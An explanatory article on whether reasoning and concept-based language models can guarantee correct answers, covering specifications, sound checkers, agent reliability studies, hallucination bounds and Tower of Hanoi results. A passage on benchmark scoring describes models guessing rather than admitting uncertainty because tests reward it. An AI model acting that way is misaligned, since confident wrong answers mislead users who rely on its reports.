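# Whether Reasoning Models and Concept-Based Models Can Guarantee Correct Outputs

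## Kinds of guarantee and the models in question

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now use these models for arithmetic, software, legal research and medical questions, and the answers are often right. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Concept-based models pass their computation through units meant to correspond to human concepts, or to whole sentences. Both designs put something a person might inspect between the question and the answer. This raises the question of whether either design can support a guarantee that the answer is correct, as distinct from a high score on a test.

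A guarantee has four parts: the property it covers, the range of cases over which that property holds, the stated assumptions it follows from, and its strength (whether the property holds in every case or only with some probability). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar division, in which a specification states the property, a "world model" describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a verifier produces the certificate.

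*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) gives a small but complete example of a guarantee. A trained block works with a language model and answers yes-or-no questions about pairs of people from chains of statements. For each of the 23 training runs that succeeded, the paper proves that the block never answers yes when the right answer is no, and that it answers every question correctly however long the chain. The guarantee does not cover statements that form a cycle or questions that name the same person twice. Its main assumption is that the block's inputs are correct, and how well the language model turns text into those inputs is measured rather than proved. A proof assistant (software in which a small trusted program checks every step of a formal proof) has also checked the argument for nine of the runs.

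### Three strengths, one multiplier

The easiest way to check a program meant to multiply any whole number by 37 is to run it on some numbers, say 1,000, and compare the outputs with the known products. If 990 are right, the program has a measured success rate of 99%. That may be very good evidence about the program, but it does not prove anything about the numbers that were not tested.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports measurements of this sort on five small language models, tested without tools on 16,991 multiplication problems. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 60.8%. Qwen3.5-2B scored 56.4% overall, but it scored 66.6% on problems with operands of one or two digits and 26.5% on three digits by three, so a different mix of problems would have changed its overall score. The researchers tested every pair of operands of up to two digits. A perfect score there would have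 proved the model correct on those 8,991 cases, provided that it always gives the same output for the same input. For three digits by four, they sampled 1,000 of the 8.1 million pairs, and no score on that sample could have proved anything about the rest.

Turning a measurement into a probability bound requires an assumption. Suppose the 1,000 test numbers are independent random draws from the same source as the numbers the program will meet in use, and the program gets all 1,000 right. A program with a failure rate of 0.3% or more would do this less than 5% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate on average, gives the same kind of guarantee. The assumption is the weak point, because conditions can change after testing. Dalrymple and colleagues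 give the example of a self-driving car with a clean test record. If human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars, the test conditions no longer match those on the road.

Some bounds need no assumption about the inputs. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) uses the distributive law to test this kind of multiplier. The tester draws a random number, splits it into two random parts and has the program compute all three products. The products of the parts should add up to the product of the whole. A program that multiplies by 38 instead of 37 would always pass this test, so the tester also feeds in pairs that sum to a power of two, because it can calculate 37 times a power of two itself by shifting binary digits. A program that is right on every input always passes, while one that is wrong on at least one input in eight fails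 with probability at least 3/4 after 96 rounds of the pair test and about 709 of the splitting test. The number of rounds does not grow with the size of the numbers.

The 3/4 is a probability over the tester's own random draws, so repeating the test improves it. Two independent runs miss such a program at most one time in sixteen. A program that passes may still err on one input in ten. The theorem also assumes the program is a fixed function, which a language model often is not. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* that two tests with identical input can give different outputs, and that most existing verification techniques do not allow for this.

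A proof for all cases requires examining how the program works. Suppose it reads the binary digits of the input from left to right and keeps a running total that starts at zero. At each digit it doubles the total, then adds 37 if the digit is 1. The total should always equal 37 times the number represented by the digits read so far. This holds at the start, when both are zero. If the total is $37m$ and the next digit is $d$, the digits now represent $2m+d$, and the total becomes $2 \cdot 37m + 37d = 37(2m+d)$. The equality therefore holds after every step, so the final total is correct for every input of any length. The proof still depends on assumptions, including that the machine adds correctly and does not run out of memory.

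Dalrymple and colleagues place all of these on a single scale for verifiers, from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and a standardised test set is level 2. A sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9, as is a formal proof, which is the special case where the bound is zero. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also counts both kinds of system as guaranteed safe, those certain to meet their specification and those with a guaranteed probability of meeting it.

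The difference between testing and proof matters in practice. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, the block from one of the failed runs was right on all 3,000 random test contexts when researchers let it run until it settled. In use, however, the model reads the block's answer after a fixed number of loops, and at that point the answers were wrong for chains of four or more statements. The proof procedure rejected the block because it failed a condition that the test could not check.

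### What "correct" refers to

A guarantee of correctness requires a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct output. For multiplication, the specification is simply that the output must equal the product of the two inputs. Calculating by hand can settle any disagreement about a particular answer.

Medical advice has no such line. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a diagnostic agent that is meant to give precise diagnoses and "precise and effective treatment recommendations", relative to a model of the human body and the patient's environment. That is fine as a statement of purpose, but no program could test an answer against it. They illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. A rule against advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable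 way to extract beliefs from a model, which nobody has for black-box systems. Harm is also a vague concept, so competent people disagree about borderline cases.

A developer can aim for a narrower guarantee, such as that no recommended dose exceeds the limit in a published table. A program can check that rule, and a guarantee of it could be worth having, but advice that satisfies it can still be bad. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system meets the user's needs.

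A property can also be too easy to satisfy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model fully satisfies a specification that only forbids asserting falsehoods.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe the usual way of building the vocabulary: start from single characters, find the most frequent adjacent pair, make it a new unit, and repeat until there are tens of thousands of units. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, in the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

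$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}/T}}$$

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

Suppose that after "7 × 8 =" only three tokens matter, and that 56 has a score of 5, 54 a score of 2 and 48 a score of 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.03%. Lowering the temperature makes the wrong answers rarer, but no positive temperature removes them, because an exponential is never zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concludes more generally that a model that gives every string some probability also gives some to false strings.

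A one-in-a-trillion chance of a wrong answer hardly matters for 7 × 8, but for other questions the chance is not small. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, a model that has just finished its initial training should have an error rate at least as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of questions about birthdays wrong.

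Another reply is to stop sampling from the whole vocabulary. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes truncation methods, which give zero probability to every token outside a chosen subset. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives an example with four candidate words, one of them in the wrong language. That word starts at 16.2%, but lowering the temperature to 0.5 pushes it out of the retained set, so it can no longer appear. Greedy decoding goes furthest and always takes the token with the highest score. These methods do exclude outputs, but by score, and a wrong token can have the highest score. Bolton and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so the errors they counted did not come from random sampling. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports from earlier work that small changes in the numbers can flip an answer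 from right to wrong even under deterministic decoding.

Training can make right answers more likely, sometimes much more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem with a known answer, a simple deterministic function compares the model's answer with the known one, and training makes rewarded outputs more probable. But no output's probability falls to zero, and the training covers only a finite set of problems. The reward usually depends on the final answer alone, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a valid derivation. A user with a new question also lacks the answer key that was available in training.

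### Reasoning models, concept bottleneck models and large concept models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by this kind of reinforcement learning, to generate a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought or trace, before its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the early examples. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, find that most reasoning models differ from earlier chat models in their training, with no obvious difference in structure. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models it tested solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications with no written reasoning, but that frontier models can't solve five-digit ones unless they write out steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found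 models generating between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, all of them produced by the sampling procedure described above.

A concept bottleneck model is typically a classifier that works in two stages. The first stage, $c = g(x)$, takes an input $x$, such as a photograph of a bird, and predicts the values $c$ of concepts that people have named in advance, such as hooked beak, white breast, and webbed feet. The second stage, $y = f(c)$, predicts the species $y$ from those values alone. A person can read the concept values, correct one, and see how the predicted species changes. However, the predicted values may carry information beyond whether each concept is present, a problem called leakage.

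A large concept model generates text like an ordinary language model, but one sentence at a time. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model predicts the next sentence's vector from the previous ones, and a decoder turns the prediction into words.

The two concept-based designs have little in common beyond the word "concept". In a bottleneck model, a concept is a named property whose value a person can read. A large concept model uses the word for roughly a sentence, represented as a vector whose individual numbers need not mean anything to a person. An argument that one design is trustworthy because it "reasons in concepts" therefore does not apply to the other.

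### Sound and complete checkers

A model's average accuracy does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Suppose a student asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Even if she knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, she has no guarantee that 42 is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example and proposes having a separate procedure check each answer.

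A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects an output that meets it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) states soundness in its strict form, with no probabilities: for every problem and every attempted solution, if the solution is incorrect, the checker outputs zero. Multiplication again supplies easy examples. A checker that looks only at the last digit of a product is complete, since every right answer passes, but it is unsound, since it accepts 46 for 7 × 8. A checker that accepts only what it finds in a printed table of one-digit products is sound but rejects every correct answer to a larger problem. One that redoes the multiplication is both. (Logicians use the same two words about systems of deduction, where soundness means that every provable sentence is true and completeness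 that every true sentence is provable. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns against running the two usages together.)

Amit and colleagues allow a small soundness error $s$. For every question and every wrong answer, the checker accepts with probability at most $s$, regardless of what produced the answer or how persuasive the case for it is. If the checker accepts a model's answers on a fraction $\beta$ of questions, the model must answer at least a fraction $\beta - s$ of all the questions correctly. They define the checker as an algorithm that a person writes and proves sound, whereas a learned checker is a trained model without such a proof.

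A sound checker can make an unreliable model useful. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested a reasoning model, R1-14B, on six-digit multiplication in base 7. The model was right 14% of the time on its first attempt, but it solved 84% of the problems within 32 attempts. With a sound and complete checker screening those attempts, the system would return a right answer to those 84% and no answer, rather than a wrong one, to the other 16%. The model is unnecessary for multiplication, because the checker could compute the product itself. The method is useful where checking is much easier than solving. For example, finding two factors of 8,633 takes a search, while confirming that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes one multiplication.

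## High accuracy and uneven reliability in reasoning models

Few of the questions people ask a language model come with a sound checker. Users usually have the model's average score on a test instead, and very different patterns of success can produce the same average.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose one model solves each task with probability 0.9, independently on each run, while another always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both score about 90% on any long test. If we run each task eight times and count it as solved only when all eight runs succeed, the first model's score drops to about 43% ($0.9^8$), while the second's stays at 90%.

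Pass@k is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in $k$ runs, and pass^k is the share it solves every time. The erratic model's pass@8 is nearly 100%, so a developer could truthfully advertise either 43% or 100% for it. Which figure matters depends on the use. The erratic model is better when a sound checker is available, because retrying will almost always produce a right answer eventually. Without a checker, the fixed model is easier to use, because users can learn which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those.

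Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish capability, which average benchmark accuracy measures, from reliability, the probability that a system performs correctly, without unacceptable side effects, across repeated demands. For systems that reason, they also require that the written steps be sound and rest on checked sources, and that repeated runs not contradict one another when the system claims certainty. They count a right answer after invalid reasoning as a failure, but accept declining to answer for lack of support as a success.

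### The Princeton study of agent reliability

The most direct measurements come from agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a booking database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and issues refunds or changes bookings. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times.

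The researchers divide reliability into four dimensions, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar actions and cost similar amounts. Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, or when data formats or the wording of instructions change. To measure predictability, the researchers had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing, then compared the ratings with the results. Safety covers how often an agent broke rules, such as the rule to refund the correct amount, and how serious the breaches were. The overall score averages the first three dimensions and excludes safety, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

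Outcome consistency, one part of the consistency score, is the average of a score given to each task. If a share $r$ of the runs on a task succeed, the task scores $(2r-1)^2$. This is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. The task scores 0.04 whichever decision is right, because $r$ is either 0.6 or 0.4.

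Over many runs, the erratic model from above would score $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$ and the fixed model would score 1. A model that failed every task every time would also score 1, because the formula measures repeatability, not correctness. The formula also somewhat overstates repeatability when there are few runs. With five runs per task, a model with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0.

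Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and they often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. Most recovered well from tool failures such as timeouts, but rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

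Reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy. They showed no significant gain in consistency on τ-bench or in predictability on GAIA. Random sampling may account for some of their inconsistency. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could to remove this effect, but the reasoning models do not let users set it, so they ran at the providers' defaults.

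Figures for a single model show more clearly which pattern real agents follow. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. If GPT-5.5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its outcome consistency over five runs would have averaged only about 0.48. So it looks more like the fixed model than the erratic one, failing mostly on the same tasks each time. But the consistency score also implies that 18% to 27% of the tasks had both successful and failed runs. GPT-5.5 was less consistent on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page reports an accuracy of 62.8% there and a combined consistency score (outcomes, actions and costs) of 0.61, against 0.84 on τ-bench.

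Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. With 26 tasks, failing one more task in every run lowers accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The researchers ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, and another scaffold might give different results. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge safety violations. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the temperature that maximises their accuracy.

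Rabanser and colleagues also answer a more fundamental objection, that reliability needs no separate measure because it will improve with accuracy, and a model that is right 100% of the time is also perfectly consistent. They reply that this holds only in the limit, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. The formula implies that if average accuracy is $a$, outcome consistency cannot fall below $(2a-1)^2$. At 62.8% accuracy that minimum is only 0.07, so a model could still be very inconsistent. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Higher accuracy therefore does limit inconsistency, but mostly when accuracy is already high.

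Even a high success rate may not be enough. An agent that succeeds on each request with probability 0.99 has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred independent requests without an error. In the researchers' view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

### One rule applied to ten inputs

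Rerunning a task tests only whether the result repeats. A guarantee covers a range of inputs, so it also matters whether a model that appears to have found a rule applies it correctly to new cases.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles well suited to this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "recolour everything inside the rectangle", turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator for such puzzles and uses it to build ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 tasks spread evenly over 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count". Each task has three worked examples and ten test queries that all follow the same rule. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

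Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight reasoning models tested, answered 63.48% of the queries correctly. It solved at least one of the ten queries on 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23.17%.

If the model had an independent 63.48% chance of answering each query correctly, it would get all ten right on about 1% of tasks. If it either found the rule and always applied it correctly or missed it entirely, it would get all ten right on about 63%. The real figure lies between the two, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. The model's accuracy was 83.27% on tasks about the centre of a grid and 33.30% on tasks about counting. Still, the model solves a single query much more often than it solves all ten, so one correct answer, or even several, is weak evidence that it has found the rule.

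Most of the tasks that Qwen3.5-27B failed were probably solvable, although three examples may not always be enough to determine a puzzle's rule. The researchers reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples. They also found that on 68.88% of tasks, all ten queries had a correct answer from at least one model.

The number of examples still seems to matter a great deal. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small model called VARC from scratch on the worked examples. It fully solved 2% of tasks when trained on three examples per task. With 24, it answered 77.4% of the queries correctly and fully solved 58.3% of tasks, better than any of the large reasoning models had done with three. A model given few examples may learn a partial rule that happens to fit them all. The larger models might also improve with more examples, but they were given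 only three in the published comparison.

The study covers only models whose weights are public, so it does not show what the strongest proprietary systems can do. The same eight models averaged 54.39% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31.18% on the new ones, so the average depends heavily on the choice of test. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, and the researchers cannot rule out that some were in the training data.

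### A lower bound on false answers

Unlike puzzles, questions of fact do not contain everything needed to answer them, and there is a mathematical argument that models should be expected to get some of them wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* made a version of this argument in 2023 for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues later extended it to errors of every kind, and to models that can answer "I don't know". They argue that producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them, so a model that would be bad at recognising them must also generate errors.

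Divide all plausible answers into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and suppose the training text contains only valid ones. Now set up a classification test. Half of its items come from the training distribution $p$, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test: label an item valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and invalid otherwise. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of items this procedure labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ for the probability that the model generates an error. Then

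$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to $A$, the set of all items above the threshold.

The proof is short. The classifier goes wrong by accepting errors inside $A$ or by rejecting valid items outside it, so

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|} + p(\text{outside } A)$$

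Every error inside $A$ has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates such errors with total probability at least $|E \cap A|/|E|$. The other term, $p(\text{outside } A)$, exceeds the model's probability of generating something outside $A$ by at most $\delta$. Each item outside $A$ is either an error, whose probability counts towards $\text{err}$, or a valid item with model probability at most $1/|E|$. These valid items together contribute at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

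For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one, and mislabels half of the test items. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero and the bound is $1 - 1/364$, about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.73%.

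If a model always answers "I don't know" and the training text always gives a date, the model puts all its probability on an answer that the text never uses. This makes $\delta$ equal to 1 and the right-hand side negative, so the theorem doesn't require the model to make any errors.

So the result depends on $\delta$ being small, which Kalai and colleagues argue is usually the case after initial training. If a model gave the items in $A$ too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would make it fit the training text better, so training would make that correction. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success.

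The earlier rule of thumb about facts that appear only once in the training text comes from a theorem with correction terms. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $sr$ the share of them whose fact appears exactly once. With probability at least 99%, the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least

$$sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays appear once among a million examples, the corrections are large and the bound is only about 7.7%, less $\delta$. With a hundred million examples it is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model comes close to the bound, so there is little room to strengthen it.

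*Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in the 2023 result and adds its own lower bounds. The first claim is that a calibrated model must sometimes generate falsehoods if enough of the facts are missing from its training text. The second is that it does so at a rate close to the probability of those missing facts.

This does not make false answers inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never gives them because it uses only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The bound constrains base models, which have had only initial training. Reasoning models have usually also had a lot of reinforcement learning, which optimizes a different objective and can increase $\delta$. The inequality still formally applies to them, but if $\delta$ is large, it may not imply that they make any errors.

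Reasoning fixes some errors but not others. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. Reasoning helped here because the error came from a poor method. But reasoning cannot work out a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text, because the model has nothing to work it out from. The model has to look it up or decline to answer.

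### Guessing, abstaining and knowing when to

Models could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" more often, and Kalai and colleagues attribute their failure to do so to the way tests are marked. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help the score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

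Suppose one model answers 70% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Another gives the same correct answers but guesses on the remaining 30% and gets a fifth of those right. The usual scoring gives the guessing model 76% and the abstaining model 70%, although the guessing model also answers 24% of the questions incorrectly. Developers who choose models by these scores will prefer the one that guesses.

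The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions of existing tests and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then earns $q - (1-q)\,t/(1-t)$ points on average, which is positive exactly when $q$ exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, the formula gives a deduction of 3 points, although the paper's text gives 2. With a 3-point deduction on a test of 100 questions, the cautious model still gets 70 points and the guesser falls to 4.

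This changes the incentive to guess, but a model can respond well to that change only if it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. This requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the answers that turn out right. Calibration is not enough, because a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

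Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but it has not improved noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones. Princeton gives GPT-5.5 a discrimination score of 0.72 on τ-bench. This means that a randomly chosen successful attempt has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The confidence scores are therefore informative, but any threshold based on them would let through many failures or reject many successes.

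No single rate describes how often current reasoning models get facts wrong. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 312 papers and company reports and concluded that the published scores cannot form one continuous ranking. Vectara, for instance, changed both the documents and the evaluation between successive versions of its hallucination test. Rates for long and short answers are not comparable either, because a longer answer makes more claims that can be false. Declining questions also affects the rate, because a model that declines hard questions is scored on an easier set.

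The effect of reasoning training on factual accuracy is just as hard to isolate. One study in the review compared 12 pairs of systems on two sets of factual questions. Four of the reasoning models had learned from worked demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and all four improved on both sets. Three had been trained with reinforcement learning alone, and all three got worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The models also differed in their training data, rewards and methods, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

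Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a test in which one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability while everything else stayed the same. They found none. They note that this leaves the trade-off unresolved and does not show that reasoning training is harmless to factual accuracy.

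## Whether longer reasoning accumulates errors or corrects them

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Each token can introduce a mistake, but the extra length also gives the model room to find and fix mistakes. Which effect is larger depends on the task and on how the surrounding software handles the intermediate steps.

### What intermediate steps add in theory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all positions at once, so the network can perform only a fixed number of consecutive operations for each new token, however long the question is. Some problems seem to need more than that, such as working out where each of five cups ends up after a long series of shuffles. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number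 of layers can solve this problem for series of every length without intermediate steps.

Writing out steps removes this limit. The model can write down the arrangement after each shuffle, read it back and apply the next one, so each token takes little computation. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can do whatever a finite-state machine can, including tracking the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

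Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can simulate any circuit of $T$ logic gates in $T$ steps, because each token of the trace can record the output of one gate. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as composing permutations, and accuracy rose sharply when the models wrote intermediate steps.

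The theorems show that some setting of the network's weights would perform the computation, but not that training finds that setting. A trained model may learn a rule that works on short inputs and fails on long ones. The constructions also assume that the model always takes the top-scoring token, whereas reasoning models usually sample. *Attention at Absolute Zero* avoided the first problem because its proof was about the weights that training had actually produced.

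Expressivity results can firmly establish what a network cannot do. If a problem is beyond what a fixed network can compute in a given number of steps, training cannot make the network solve every instance in that many steps.

### The accumulation argument

A common argument concludes that long reasoning is bound to fail. It assumes that the answer is right only if all $n$ steps are right, that each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and that wrong steps are never corrected. The probability of a right answer is then $p^n$. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) puts this probability at just under 37% if each token is right 99.99% of the time, and below 0.005% if each is right 99.9% of the time.

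The argument does not strictly need independent steps. Let $q_i$ be the probability that step $i$ is right, given that all the earlier steps were right. Then it is always true that

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = q_1\, q_2 \cdots q_n$$

This product shrinks towards zero if every $q_i$ stays below some fixed value under 1. It may not if $q_i$ rises towards 1 during a run, which can happen when errors are correlated. Suppose half of a model's runs use a flawless method, and the other half use a method that goes wrong on 10% of steps. The model gets its first step right 95% of the time. If $q_i$ stayed at 0.95, only about 0.6% of runs ($0.95^{100}$) would complete a hundred steps without an error. But about half do, because the runs that are still correct after the early steps mostly use the flawless method.

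Dependence between steps can also make long reasoning less reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's output becomes less reliable as the text it has to read gets longer. If so, later steps are more likely to fail than earlier ones, and a success rate measured on short tasks overstates performance on long ones.

A model that repairs its own errors can complete longer tasks. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time, and the model finds and fixes 90% of its wrong steps. The success rate per step is then 99.9%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from about 0.004% to 37%. At 10,000 steps, however, it falls back below 0.005%. A fixed rate of repair therefore delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. To keep the chance of success from falling on longer tasks, the error rate after repair has to fall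 as the number of steps rises.

The length of a trace also differs from the number of steps a problem requires. A model may use half its tokens to check its work. Checks that work make the longer trace more reliable, but faulty ones can replace a right step with a wrong one.

### The Tower of Hanoi experiments

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test of whether errors accumulate, because its rules stay the same as the solution gets longer. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first and the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for twenty.

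*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two rows of counters by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks. The researchers sampled 25 answers for each puzzle size, and most of the models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator then replayed each list of moves. For the Tower of Hanoi, it accepted any legal route to the goal and rejected any answer with an illegal move.

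On the smallest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better at medium sizes. Beyond some size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. In River Crossing, accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, though they had plenty of tokens left.

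Even when the prompt included a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that the models only had to follow it, they failed at about the same number of disks as they did without it. A transformer could in principle express this computation, but the models still made errors when executing it.

The model's error rate per move must have been higher with eight disks than with five, even near the start, because a constant rate does not explain these results. If "almost every time" with five disks means 95%, then each of the 31 moves was right about 99.8% of the time. At that rate, the model should solve eight disks about 66% of the time, and the first wrong move in its failed attempts should come around move 120 on average. Its accuracy with eight disks was close to zero, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. The pattern was also irregular, since Claude sometimes made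 over 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

The traces show that models repair errors, but only on some puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every candidate solution from Claude's traces and ran it through the simulator. On medium-sized puzzles, wrong candidates tended to come first and right ones later. On easy puzzles, the right solution often came early, and the model then tried wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, the traces contained no right solution, and the model often stayed with an early wrong one.

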